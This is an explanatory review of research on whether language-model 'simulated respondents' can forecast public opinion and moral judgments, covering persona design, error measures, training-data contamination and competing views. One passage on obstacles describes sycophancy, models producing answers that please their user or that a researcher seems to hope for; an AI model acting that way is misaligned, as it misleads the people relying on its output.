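# Can AI Simulations of People Predict Moral and Social Reactions?

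## What these systems are and what they are asked to predict

A simulated respondent is an AI model that answers questions in place of a person. A researcher describes a person or a population to the model, gives it a survey question, a moral dilemma, a gamble or a piece of news, and treats the reply as a forecast of how real people would react. Some writers also call these models "synthetic respondents", and a set of them a "silicon sample". They are almost always large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, which learn from enormous amounts of text to predict how a text continues.

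The main attraction of simulating people is that a model answers almost at once, while surveys and experiments with people take time and a good deal of money. In *Frontiers in Making up People*, a blog post for his graduate seminar on forecasting, the machine-learning researcher Ben Recht (2026) reports multiple startups and hundreds of research papers on the idea, but writes that he is "still confused why anyone thinks this is a good idea".

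### From one persona to a population

Suppose a government wants to change its rule on organ donation. At present, people become donors by signing a register. Under the new rule, called deemed consent, every adult would count as a willing donor unless they had registered an objection. The health ministry asks a model how many adults would support the change.

A simulation starts with a persona, a short description of a person, such as a 58-year-old retired nurse who lives in a small town, goes to church most weeks and votes for the centre-right party. To estimate a national figure, the ministry needs hundreds of personas, in the same proportions as the country's population. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) describes the usual method, which is to sample age, sex, education and income so that the personas match the people in the original study.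 Personas can also be based on real people. To simulate Moldova, *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) samples Moldovans who took part in an international values survey and turns each one's answers into a persona.

The model then receives a prompt, a text containing the persona, a summary of the new rule, the question with its answer options, and an instruction to answer as this person would. A language model gives every possible next word a probability, so the software can either let it pick one option or read the probabilities directly, such as 60% "support", 30% "oppose" and 10% "not sure". Researchers can also use the prompt to ask the model to write out such percentages itself.

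The ministry then adds up. In symbols, with $b$ standing for a type of persona,

$$\text{estimated support} = \sum_b P(\text{support} \mid b) \times (\text{share of } b \text{ in the population}).$$

A census or a good survey supplies the shares. The other factor comes from the model alone, and most of the dispute about simulated respondents is about that factor. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026) describes two ways to add up the answers, counting single choices or averaging stated probabilities, and the results can differ widely. If every persona has a 60% chance of supporting the rule, averaging gives 60% support, but counting each persona's most likely answer gives 100%.

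A team at Brigham Young University introduced this recipe and the name silicon sampling in *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022; published in *Political Analysis* in 2023). The team used GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, and wrote a first-person backstory for each participant in a large academic survey of American voters. Each backstory gave up to ten facts, including race, age, ideology, party and church attendance. It ended with an unfinished sentence, "In 2016, I voted for", and the team recorded the probability that GPT-3 gave to each candidate's name. GPT-3 put Mitt Romney's 2012 share at 39.1%, compared with 40.4% among the real participants. It put Donald Trump's share at 43.2% in 2016, compared with 47.7% among participants, and at 47.2% in 2020, compared with 41.2%. For individual participants, the predicted vote matched the reported one 85% to 89% of the time.

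Those results were surprising at the time, but much of the accuracy came from the backstories. Anyone told that a voter is a strong Republican can guess the vote. The match was 97% among strong partisans but only 53%, close to chance, among pure independents in 2020.

### Five designs

Role-play from a persona, as in the ministry's example, is the oldest of the five designs in use and is still common. Its weakness is that the persona describes a person in little detail. Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) warn in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* that a prompt such as "You are a 40-year old Hispanic man" may steer a model towards text written about a group as well as text written by its members, and so towards stereotype.

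A digital twin replaces the sketch with a record of one real person. *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, describes how researchers interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and put a person's whole transcript into the prompt each time they questioned that person's twin. The twins matched participants' survey answers 85% as accurately as the participants matched their own answers two weeks later. Long questionnaires can replace interviews. One public dataset, summarised in *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026), holds more than 500 answers from each of 2,058 people. The instruction to the model can be as simple as "remain consistent with the persona's past survey responses", which comes from a prompt in *LLM Personas as a Substitute for Field Experiments in Method Benchmarking* (2025).

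Researchers can also change the model instead of the prompt, by training it further on records of what people chose. This is called fine-tuning. Centaur, the best-known example, is Meta's Llama-3.1-70B fine-tuned on data from 160 psychology experiments. A later project used 2.9 million answers from about 400,000 participants in 210 experiments. The case for fine-tuning is that companies train their chatbots to be helpful and agreeable, which, Anthis and colleagues argue, often makes them a poor likeness of a typical person.

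Unlike the personas in the designs described so far, interacting agents communicate with each other. Each persona reads what others write, replies, and may change its answer. *Too Open for Opinion?* (2025) describes such set-ups as a way to watch themes emerge from a group, and *From Survey Personas to LLM Agents* (2026) applies one to preferences about transport policy. For organ donation, the ministry could introduce a rumour into a simulated network, perhaps that doctors give up sooner on registered donors, and track how opinion changes over the simulated weeks. Researchers simulated interacting agents before language models existed, but in those traditional agent-based models they had to write every agent's rules by hand.

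In the last design, the researcher drops the persona and asks the model directly what percentage of adults in a country would, for example, support deemed consent. In *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked most of their sixteen models questions in this form, giving each a description of the population, the question and the options. They also tried a panel of sixteen personas per question, which did not consistently beat the direct request. *What Would GPT Click* (2026) tested simulations of where people would first click on a screen. Simulating participants one at a time gave a worse distribution of clicks than a single prompt for the whole population in 96% of the tasks, though the single prompt did not do especially well either. Anthis and colleagues cite one team that found directly elicited distributions "wildly inaccurate" in its own setting. Direct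 questions do not always work well, but the results suggest that a model can forecast a population's responses without impersonating anyone in it.

### Six targets

"Predicting how people will react" can mean at least six things. For the organ-donation rule, in roughly rising order of difficulty, they are:

1. The average judgment: what share of adults supports the rule.
2. The spread of judgments: how many are strongly for it, mildly for it, undecided or against, and how that differs between groups.
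3. One person's answer: which box the retired nurse would tick.
4. A treatment effect: how far support rises among people who first read about a patient waiting for a kidney, compared with people who read nothing.
5. An action: who files an objection once the law is in force.
6. A collective outcome: whether objections snowball after a hospital scandal, and how many transplants take place the year after.

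Predicting one of these targets well does not establish that a system can predict the next. It is tempting to assume otherwise because people most want predictions of the hard targets, which are harder to check. In *This human study did not involve human subjects*, Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) describe a common pattern in which researchers show that a model matches people in one setting, then use it in place of people in a related setting where no human data exist. They argue that such a match cannot rule out systematic error in the new setting.

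A model can predict the average answer accurately and still get the spread of answers wrong. Huang and Lee (2026), in *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, had three models predict how 340 Americans had answered a question on whether vaccines are safe. The average of Google's Gemini 3 Flash's predictions was within 0.05 points of the true average on a five-point scale. But the model put 63% of its predictions in a single category, and predicted the neutral answer for only 1% of people when 26% had chosen it. The gap was much wider on a housing question in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), where 98.8% of the personas run on OpenAI's GPT-6-sol put the same option among their top two choices, compared with 33.7% of real respondents. Smith (2026), in the Pew Research Center report *How well synthetic samples replicate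 public opinion*, also finds that synthetic samples tend to make some answers look nearly universal, and that they tend to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups.

A simulation can match the overall distribution of answers perfectly and still get individuals wrong. Randomly shuffling everyone's answers, for example, would leave the totals unchanged but give many people the wrong answer. Improving accuracy on one measure can also reduce it on the other. When Huang and Lee rewrote their prompts in the style of a formal survey record, Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed better with individual answers about federal oversight of vaccine safety, but its overall distribution of answers became less accurate.

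Treatment effects show why the order is only rough. An effect is a difference between two averages, so an error common to both cancels out. A model that overstates support by ten points both with and without the kidney story still gets the effect exactly right. Effects can also be harder to predict than opinions, because a twin may contain all of a person's settled opinions but no information about what would shift them.

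Actions are a different kind of target from survey answers. Recht separates measurements from forecasts, and observes that the percentage of voters who would choose a candidate today is much less real than the count of ballots. Support for deemed consent likewise exists as an answer to a question, and a different wording might produce a different figure. A clerk can count the objections on the register, and filing one takes some effort, unlike ticking "oppose" in a survey. A collective outcome also depends on how people influence one another, and it happens only once, so there is little to check a model against.

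### Three measures of error

Say the ministry drafts four letters explaining the rule. A model predicts how many percentage points each letter will add to support for it, and then an experiment with real people measures the actual effects.

| Letter | Real effect | Predicted effect | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| C | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| D | 9 | 18 | 9 |

Correlation, written $r$, runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the predictions $p$ rise and fall with the real values $y$:

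$$r = \frac{\sum (p_i - \bar p)(y_i - \bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum (p_i - \bar p)^2 \, \sum (y_i - \bar y)^2}}$$

where $\bar p$ and $\bar y$ are the two averages. Here $r$ is 0.99, almost perfect. But the average prediction is 8 points and the average real effect is 4, so the predictions are twice too large, and $r$ gives no hint of it. Doubling every prediction again would leave $r$ unchanged.

Mean absolute error is the average size of the misses, here (1 + 3 + 3 + 9) / 4 = 4 points. Root-mean-square error (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared miss, here √((1 + 9 + 9 + 81) / 4) = 5 points. RMSE is higher because squaring gives more weight to the large miss on letter D. For comparison, Bang and colleagues calculate that a poll of 100 randomly chosen people has an RMSE of about 4.9 points when opinion divides 60 to 40.

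Which measure matters depends on the decision. The model's predictions help the ministry choose which letter to send, but not decide whether a letter is worth the postage. They missed by 4 points on average, and predicting zero for every letter would have done equally well. Halving the predictions would cut the mean absolute error to a quarter of a point, but nobody would know to halve them without first testing some letters on real people.

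Steve Bickley, of Queensland University of Technology, describes a similar real study, published in *Nature* by Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues, in which GPT-4 predicted the results of 70 American experiments. Its predictions correlated strongly with the real effects but were about twice as large.

### Training cutoffs and backtests

Developers train a model on text collected up to a date called the training cutoff. Most tests of simulated respondents are backtests, meaning that the outcome was already known when the model made its prediction. If the outcome was also published before the cutoff, the model may have seen it during training. A high score could then reflect either an ability to predict how people react or recall of the published results, and readers cannot tell which from the score alone.

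Bang and colleagues' results suggest that models remember the answers to some surveys. They measure a model by the number of randomly chosen people whose answers would give an equally accurate estimate. Claude Fable 5.2 was worth 345 people on 21 questions from the General Social Survey, a much-cited American survey, but between 13 and 79 on six other survey programmes. They also tested models on 250 poll questions from October and November 2026, after every model in the test had been trained, and allowed no web search so that the models could not look up the results. The models were worth between 7 and 49 people on these questions, and their ranking hardly changed. Memory therefore probably inflates some scores a great deal but does not account for all of the models' skill.

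The early study of voting shows how hard it is to separate recall from prediction. GPT-3's training text ended in 2019, so only the last of the three elections, in 2020, came after it. GPT-3's estimate of the overall vote share was furthest off that year, by six points. But the 2020 backstories also lacked two facts that the earlier ones included, and GPT-3's predictions correlated slightly better with individual votes in 2020 than in the earlier elections.

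Choosing questions from after a model's training cutoff ensures that it cannot have memorized the answers. The questions can still be easy, though, because opinion often barely changes. For poll questions repeated within five weeks, Bang and colleagues found that the previous result alone was as informative as surveying 286 people, so a forecast also has to beat simpler methods. Researchers who can already see the outcome can also try several prompts and report the best. A forward forecast, which researchers fix and date before the outcome exists, prevents both this and memorization. In a 2025 review of the field, Anthis and colleagues found three studies that had tested models on data the models could not have seen, and none that had registered a model's predictions in advance.

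## Three views on whether the predictions can be relied on

Researchers can give different advice based on the same results because few tests have used outcomes that could not have been in the models' training data. Some would use the predictions now for work in which a mistake would do little harm. Others would use them only together with new answers from people. A third group thinks simulated respondents cannot replace people at all.

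### Good enough to guide research, and improving

Optimists point out that a language model learns to predict what people write. People write about what they want, fear, buy and condemn, so a model that predicts this text well has probably learned a good deal about them. Horton, Filippas and Manning (2023), in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, call such a system *Homo silicus*, an implicit computational model of a human. The name plays on *Homo economicus*, the calculating person of economics textbooks. Economists know that nobody is quite like that, but they still learn from giving this imaginary person a budget and some information and working out what would happen. Horton and colleagues propose using a language model in the same way.

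The optimists can also cite GPT-4's success in the *Nature* study by Ashokkumar and colleagues, and the finding by Danica Dillion, Kurt Gray and colleagues that GPT-3.5 rated moral scenarios much as people do.

Their last premise is that many decisions can tolerate errors. Researchers run a pilot study, which is a small trial, to find problems before the expensive study begins. If a model wrongly flags a question as confusing, they lose an afternoon. When they choose between messages, such as the ministry's four letters, they only need to know which one works best. Anthis and colleagues therefore recommend using simulations now for pilot studies and for exploratory research, where finding interesting possibilities can matter more than avoiding false leads. Jacy Anthis goes further in a 2025 article from Stanford University, describing an opportunity to "add them into any part of the social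 science research pipeline".

Anthis and colleagues are more careful in the paper itself, where they name five obstacles to wider use and call all of them tractable. The first is a lack of diversity, since simulated answers vary less than people's do. The second is bias, which they define as systematic inaccuracy about a particular group. By that definition, a simulation that matches a stereotype isn't biased if the stereotype is accurate. About 90% of Fortune 500 executives were men in 2024, so a model that made half of them women would be inaccurate. A model that made most American pharmacists men would also be inaccurate, because 60% of them are now women.

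Sycophancy, the third obstacle, is a model's tendency to produce answers that please its user. It can make simulated people too agreeable, and it may also bias the results towards what the researcher seems to hope for. The fourth, which Anthis and colleagues call "alienness", is that a model may match human answers through a process no human mind uses, in which case the match may break down on closer inspection. Generalization, the fifth, is the problem of staying accurate on unfamiliar questions and populations.

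The paper proposes specific remedies for the first three, such as replacing a line of demographic facts with a long interview, or asking the model to forecast responses as an expert would instead of role-playing the person. It offers much less for alienness and generalization. Apart from richer descriptions of people, it mostly proposes developing better theories of how models work and testing again as models improve.

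Anthis and colleagues expect simulations to improve. Most studies so far have used only a few of the known methods, and a modest amount of fine-tuning for simulation might make the predictions much better. They also suggest, much more speculatively, that artificial minds may come to resemble human ones because both face pressure to model the world accurately and efficiently. They acknowledge that further training as assistants could make models less like people. If the obstacles are overcome, they would use simulations to repeat published studies, to check whether a result depends on how the researchers designed the study, and eventually to run whole studies, including trials of national policies that nobody could run on real people.

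### Useful only with fresh human data

A model that predicted a survey on blood donation almost perfectly might still be wrong about organ donation, and the ministry could not find out by simulating more people. A larger survey of real people is more precise because chance errors cancel out, but a fault in the model affects every persona, so 10,000 simulated answers can be as wrong as 100.

Hullman and colleagues base their argument on this kind of error. They accept simulation for exploratory work, in which a researcher might run many designs on a model, drop the ones that participants would misunderstand, and test the most promising on people. But confirmatory research aims to establish whether a stated hypothesis is true, and scientists expect a guarantee about how far off its estimate is likely to be. Hullman and colleagues argue that a model's resemblance to people, however close, cannot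 provide that guarantee.

They review the kinds of resemblance that researchers report. In some studies, the effects found in the model's responses point in the same direction as the human ones or correlate with them. In others, the model behaves as economic theory predicts, or human judges cannot tell its writing from a person's. That last result is especially weak evidence for a forecast, because it shows only that a simulated opinion is plausible, and an opinion can be plausible even if hardly anybody holds it.

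Their alternative is to put the same questions to some real people and use the model's errors on those answers to correct its other predictions. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) applies this to experiments by treating predictions as additional measurements. It shows that, under stated conditions, the estimated treatment effect stays right on average and the predictions make it more precise. A poor model then saves researchers little money, but it does not bias their estimate. Hullman and colleagues warn that even a decent model may save only a modest amount, because human behaviour varies so much.

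### Conditions for simulating a focus group

*Fake Plastic Voters* (Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed rules for when to involve real people, in this case for political parties. Parties often use focus groups, in which six to ten people discuss a topic for up to two hours while researchers watch. Software can now simulate such a discussion in far less time. Novelli and colleagues first ask what the party wants the group for.

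A political party that wants to understand how voters form and defend their opinions in conversation needs a group of real people, however little is at stake. Simulated participants agree too readily, drift away from their original personas, and lose minority opinions. Interviewed in *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026), Claudio Novelli calls one of these problems the "average persona effect". Models imitate average behaviour well and outliers badly, but in politics the outliers often change other people's minds.

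Or the party may already have several slogans and want to know which works best. In that case simulation is acceptable, under conditions that get stricter the more harm a mistake would do.

| Use of the result | What Novelli and colleagues require |
|---|---|
| Internal brainstorming | Personas written from a prompt are enough |
| Real choices that are limited and fairly easy to reverse, such as allocating resources | Personas built from data about voters, with quick feedback from people to correct them |
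| Paid advertising or targeting of voters | Correction with human feedback is compulsory, and live groups or experiments must support the final decision |

Novelli and colleagues illustrate the rules with an imaginary campaign that has three messages, A, B and C. Simulated swing voters respond most to A, though they doubt its credibility, and show little interest in C. The party then holds three focus groups with real swing voters, who also doubt A, but for different reasons, and respond most to B. The party chooses B and simulates an opponent's attacks on it. It finds that B is vulnerable on cost, so it rewrites the message and tests the new version on another live group before buying any advertising. The outcome is invented, so it is not evidence that the rules work. The example is also stricter than the rules, because the party uses live groups at a stage where the rules would allow a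 well-grounded simulation.

Some of Novelli and colleagues' concerns would remain even if the simulations were accurate. A faction inside a party could keep running simulations until one supported its position. Staff who stop running live groups would also gradually lose the ability to tell polite agreement from real enthusiasm, and the party could not rebuild that skill during an electoral crisis. Novelli and colleagues would ban simulating a rival's voters to design attacks on that rival, refining messages meant to keep certain groups from voting, and optimising disinformation. They admit that these bans would need enforcement.

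### No substitute for people

Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, start from the same training process as the optimists but draw the opposite conclusion. Because a model learns from sequences of words, it should handle new text that resembles its training text, but it may not handle text that looks similar and means something else. If the ministry changed "unless they had registered an objection" to "even if they had registered an objection", most people would be appalled, although nearly every word is the same. Schröder and colleagues expect models to react too little to such changes. Psychologists run experiments because they don't know how people will respond to something new, which is where a model would be least dependable.

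Developers also train models on people's ratings of their replies, but Schröder and colleagues argue that this training, too, operates on text. The strength of their argument depends on how closely today's models still follow surface wording. They acknowledge that larger models make fewer mistakes with negations and opposites.

They also draw on two arguments by other researchers. Van Rooij and colleagues proved that no feasible procedure can use observations alone to find a model that responds as people do to every possible input. Every model must therefore fail somewhere, but the proof does not show where, and a ministry with a single question about organ donation might never encounter a failure. Harding and colleagues argue that even if a model were almost always right, researchers would need human answers to make sure that a given case was not an exception, and would then no longer need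 the model. Holders of the second view would reply that a human sample too small to give a precise answer by itself may still be enough to correct a model.

*Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* adds the objection that agreement between a model and people does not explain why people respond as they do. This matters less to a ministry that only wants a predicted percentage than to a psychologist who wants to know what produced it.

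Survey organisations tend to argue from their experience with public opinion. Smith (2026) concludes in Pew Research Center's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* that surveys of digital twins estimate public opinion poorly, especially for some groups. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, states its position in the title of *Human Data Remain Essential in the Age of Synthetic Respondents*. Its methodologist Joshua Lerner is enthusiastic about many uses of AI in surveys, but he still holds in *The Promise & Pitfalls of AI-Augmented Survey Research* (2024) that language models "cannot fully capture the nuances of human behavior".

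A separate objection is about legitimacy. The survey company Verian argues that a synthetic sample lacks the "legitimacy of real human responses", which matters most when the results shape public policy. Jennifer Stromer-Galley, who studies political campaigns at Syracuse University, told Karpas that she fears a loop in which politicians ask an AI what the public thinks and then repeat the answer to the public as fact. More accurate predictions would not fully answer this objection, because nobody has actually cast a predicted vote, and people who answer a survey can say something that nobody predicted.

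In practice, the third view is closer to the second than it sounds. Schröder and colleagues call language models useful but unreliable and recommend checking them against human responses in every new application.

### Money on both sides

NORC runs a paid survey panel called AmeriSpeak, and Verian and Verasight also depend on demand for real respondents. Companies that sell simulated respondents have the opposite financial interest. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* found that they did not.

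A financial interest can influence which tests companies run and publish, though it does not make a result wrong. NAXION's *The Evolutionary Advance of Synthetic Respondents* points out that vendors rarely submit their products for independent testing, so most outside researchers build their own simulated respondents from a general-purpose model. NAXION thinks many of these homemade versions are almost certain to perform poorly. The best commercial systems could therefore be better than the published tests suggest. NAXION does not claim that they are, and buyers cannot find out unless vendors allow independent testing.

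### Where the views part

Predicting the average effect may be enough for a ministry choosing between letters, and many of the successes that optimists cite are average effects in samples of the whole American population. But *LLMs as behavioral study participants* (2025), a post on a statistics blog, argues that experimenters usually want to know the limits of an effect, and that simulations may distort results more when the effect differs between people.

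The views also imply different levels of accuracy for outcomes that could not have been in the model's training data. A model that has learned how people think should predict these nearly as well as older outcomes, while one that has mainly learned which words go together should do worse, especially when familiar words describe an unfamiliar situation.

It is less clear, on any of the three views, whether forecasts that are accurate about what people say are also accurate about what they do. Anthis and colleagues concede that training text reflects what people say on the internet more than what they do elsewhere. Correcting the forecasts with human data would not close this gap if the data were survey answers, because the corrected forecasts would still predict only what people say.

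It is also unclear whether the forecasts hold for minorities and individuals. The ministry could have an accurate national figure and still not know that one religious community was about to object almost unanimously. Anthis and colleagues hope that long interviews will give models enough detail to predict individuals accurately, but Pew's conclusion about twins suggests that detail may not be enough.

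The widest disagreement is over whether simulations can predict how people behave in groups. Anthis and colleagues hope eventually to simulate large-scale policy changes, while Novelli and colleagues would not trust a simulation to show how eight voters form their opinions in conversation. Anthis and colleagues suggest testing parts of a simulated society against studies of real people. That would help, but even if each simulated person answered a survey correctly, small errors in how they respond to each other could still build up.

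## Do models judge right and wrong as people do?

The best-known early success of simulated respondents was in moral judgment. In 2023, Danica Dillion, Kurt Gray and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rate 464 short scenarios from earlier psychology studies, ranging from yelling at a waiter to seriously harming someone. The model's ratings correlated at 0.95 with the average human ratings. Schröder and colleagues note that the match held across ages and genders.

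### What a high correlation can hide

Matthew Grizzard and colleagues repeated the comparison with 60 moral, immoral and neutral situations, 940 people and two OpenAI models, text-davinci-003 and GPT-4o. The correlations were high again. But according to Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026), the models' ratings clearly differed from the human ones in 52 of the 60 situations. The models rated good and neutral acts as better than people did, and bad acts as worse. They also gave many situations the same score. One model's ratings had nine different values and the other's had 16, while the human ratings had 57.

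A correlation can be this high because most of these scenarios are plainly good or plainly bad. Schröder and colleagues published the average human ratings of 30 scenarios from the 2023 study, on a scale from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical). Sixteen are good deeds, such as rescuing a kitten from a tree, and 14 are bad ones, such as shaking a crying baby. None has an average rating within 1.9 points of zero. Giving every good deed the same score and every bad deed the same lower score would produce a correlation of 0.99 with these averages. The four language models that Schröder and colleagues tested reached 0.97 to 0.99. These correlations show that the models can tell good deeds from bad ones, but are almost no evidence of whether they can tell which of two bad deeds is worse.

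The exaggeration also appears when a model has to choose. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (2025) tested models on dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare. On a measure where 0 means no preference and 1 means always sparing the same side, people scored about 0.6 for preferring humans to animals and about the same for preferring larger groups to smaller ones. The GPT-4 models scored above 0.9 on both. Someone using these models to forecast the majority view would usually be right, but would badly underestimate how many people disagree.

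### When a few words change the meaning

To test their view that models follow surface wording, Schröder and colleagues rewrote each of the 30 scenarios to look nearly the same but mean something different. 374 Americans rated either the originals or the new versions. The average human rating of a scenario changed by 2.20 points, compared with 0.42 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 1.18 for Llama-3.1-70B and 1.25 for Centaur, its fine-tuned version. On the rewritten scenarios, the models' correlations with people fell to between 0.46 and 0.64.

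One original scenario described a campaign to release wrongfully convicted prisoners. People rated it 2.6 on average, and GPT-4o-mini rated it 3.86. When "wrongfully" became "rightfully", the human rating fell to −1.35, while GPT-4o-mini's barely changed, at 3.81.

Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments*, reply that some of the rewritten scenarios made little sense. In one, "Person X rescued a tree from an injured kitten", and in another, someone closes an elevator door on an elderly mosquito. They asked 727 people, matched to the American population on age, gender and ethnicity, how confusing each scenario was. Schröder and colleagues' new versions averaged 2.70 for confusion, compared with 1.45 for the originals. People also disagreed more about how to rate the new versions, which makes the human average a less stable target.

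Dillion and colleagues then wrote new versions of 72 of the 2023 scenarios. They changed how much help or harm an act caused, how vulnerable the victim was, or whether the act was intentional, while keeping the situations sensible. The new versions had never been published, so they were unlikely to be in the models' training data.

| Model | Correlation, 72 original scenarios | Correlation, 72 new scenarios | Typical miss (RMSE) over all 144, in points |
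|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.97 | 0.94 | 1.2 |
| GPT-5 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 1.0 |
| Qwen-3-32B | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.8 |

Over all 144 scenarios, the correlations ranged from 0.93 for GPT-3.5 to 0.97 for GPT-5. The average error was 0.08 points larger on the new scenarios than on the originals, a difference that could be chance. This is good evidence that models can follow a change in meaning when the sentence describes something that could happen. Some of the gap between a model and a human sample is sampling noise, but the models' errors were several times larger than the 0.23-point difference in a scenario's average ratings that Dillion and colleagues found when they repeatedly split their human sample into random halves.

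The reply is less convincing about Schröder and colleagues' own scenarios, where the models' ratings were off by 1.08 points more on the new versions than on the originals. Adjusting for how confusing people found each scenario reduces this gap to 0.63 points, and also adjusting for human disagreement reduces it to 0.44, which is no longer statistically significant. But with only 30 pairs of scenarios, the 95% interval around that last figure runs from −0.21 to 1.08, so the data are compatible with no gap and with one as large as before. The second adjustment could also hide a real weakness, as Dillion and colleagues acknowledge, because models may be worse at hard cases.

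GPT-4o-mini also misjudged clearly worded sentences, including the one about rightfully convicted prisoners and one about a person who pays off debts before buying food for their children. People rated the debt sentence at −0.32, while GPT-4o-mini rated it at 3.81. GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, and newer models may well do better on such sentences.

A separate problem is that models' choices can shift when a prompt changes but its meaning does not. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found this when they changed the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". They conclude that earlier findings about models' moral judgments do not hold up. Dillion and colleagues did not test such changes, so their results do not answer this criticism.

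In their results, GPT-5's predictions of how confusing people would find each scenario correlated with people's own ratings at 0.81, compared with 0.31 for GPT-3.5. Whichever side is right, a researcher could therefore use a current model to catch badly worded questions before paying any participants.

### Asking for the disagreement directly

Researchers usually simulate disagreement about a moral question by asking a model the question hundreds of times and treating each reply as one person's answer. The replies tend to be nearly identical, which is one reason simulated populations seem to agree more than real ones do.

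Dillion and colleagues compared this method with asking the model directly how people's answers would be distributed. In one version, the model estimated the percentage of people who would choose each of the nine ratings. In another, it estimated the average rating and the standard deviation, which measures how widely answers spread around the average. The researchers then used these two numbers to draw a bell curve, cut off at the ends of the scale.

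They scored each method by total variation distance, the share of predicted answers that would have to move to a different option to match the real distribution. That share was 54% when GPT-5 answered each question 500 times and 27% when it estimated the percentages directly. Weaker models had trouble estimating percentages. Qwen-3-32B produced usable ones for only 81 of the 144 scenarios, and did better when it estimated the average and standard deviation. So part of the narrowness that critics observe comes from how the models are asked, although even GPT-5's best prediction put more than a quarter of the answers on the wrong option.

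The models were much less able to predict their own mistakes. GPT-5's stated confidence in a rating was almost uncorrelated with the size of its error (−0.02), and GPT-4o-mini's ratings were slightly further off when it reported more confidence. GPT-5 was better at predicting how much people would disagree. Its estimates of the standard deviation of people's ratings had a correlation of 0.53 with the real values. A prediction that people will disagree is therefore a better warning sign for users than low stated confidence.

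In *When Proxy Agents Disagree, Do Humans Mirror?*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested predictions of moral disagreement against new human answers. They fine-tuned versions of BERT, a small language model from 2018, on a large set of human decisions in moral dilemmas, so that different versions imitated different individuals. They then picked the dilemmas on which these versions disagreed most and gave them to people, who also disagreed. Deng and colleagues present the method as a way to manipulate how much people disagree, and they call for ethical guidelines against misuse.

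### Family values in 32 countries

The moral scenarios came from psychology experiments, and Americans rated them. Dillion and colleagues also used a survey of attitudes to family life and gender roles from the International Social Survey Programme, which interviews national samples of at least 1,000 adults. They had two models predict the average answers to 36 questions in 32 countries. The data came out in August 2025, after both models' training cutoffs, although the training text could have included results from the survey's four earlier rounds.

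For the questions about family life, the correlations across countries and questions were 0.60 for GPT-4.1 and 0.50 for Llama-3.3-70B, much lower than for the moral scenarios. This drop exaggerates the difference in accuracy, because average answers to the family questions lie closer together than ratings of kindness and cruelty, so an error of the same size lowers the correlation more. GPT-4.1's typical error was about a sixth of the answer scale, compared with about an eighth for GPT-5 on the moral scenarios. The family questions are a better guide to what a ministry could expect, because governments rarely need to find out whether the public disapproves of obvious wrongs such as shaking a baby.

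Accuracy varied a good deal between countries. GPT-4.1 was typically off by 0.5 points for the United States and 0.9 for Japan, where its correlation with the real averages was only 0.34. Llama's closest matches were India and South Africa, and France was among the worst for both models, so accuracy was not consistently higher for Western countries.

Predicting individuals was even harder. Dillion and colleagues gave Llama seven facts about each of 16,000 participants, including age, religion and education, and had it answer as that person. Its answers had a correlation of only 0.28 with the participants' actual answers, and many simulated panels use personas no more detailed than these. The combined persona answers also matched the overall distribution of people's answers less closely than the percentages Llama gave when asked for them directly. For the 32 countries together, 37% of the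 persona answers would have had to change to match that distribution, compared with 24% for the direct estimates.

### When a judgment decides who gets a kidney

Nobody has to give anything up to rate an act. But in many cases that matter to a government, someone has to act on the judgment, and in those cases models differ from people in more specific ways.

In *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared several models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 realistic dilemmas. Where self-interest conflicted with the common good, the models were more altruistic than the participants. Where breaking a moral rule would produce better results overall, the models showed a stronger omission bias, a preference for doing nothing over acting. In a second study with 490 people, every model except GPT-4o, unlike the participants,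 also leaned towards answering "no" however the question was worded. If a ministry asked such a model whether to keep the present donor register, and then whether to replace it, the model might answer "no" both times.

*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) takes its scenarios from an earlier study of kidney transplants. Two patients need the same kidney. Patient A has no history of unhealthy behaviour, while patient B drank heavily, smoked or used drugs. The researchers put the study's questions to 12 models and tested seven of them both with and without extended reasoning, for a total of 19 versions.

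People and models rated patient B's responsibility for the behaviour almost equally, averaging 4.42 and 4.43 on a five-point scale. When deciding who should get the kidney, 67.6% of people chose patient A, 3.2% chose patient B, and the rest chose at random. Most of the models chose at random nearly every time. Models using extended reasoning picked patient A in 9.4% of their answers, and the others did so in 24.7%. The models also rated deciding on the basis of behaviour as more unfair than people did (5.6 versus 3.9 on a seven-point scale).

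Hosseini and colleagues read the reasoning that some models wrote out before answering. In most cases where a model had rated the patient highly responsible and still chose at random, the reasoning mentioned the patient's responsibility but gave fairness or equal treatment as grounds for disregarding it. Many ethicists would defend that answer, but it is badly wrong as a forecast of public opinion, and more capable models do not seem to correct the error. Extended reasoning generally brought the models' ratings of responsibility closer to people's, but their decisions stayed as far from people's as before or moved further away.

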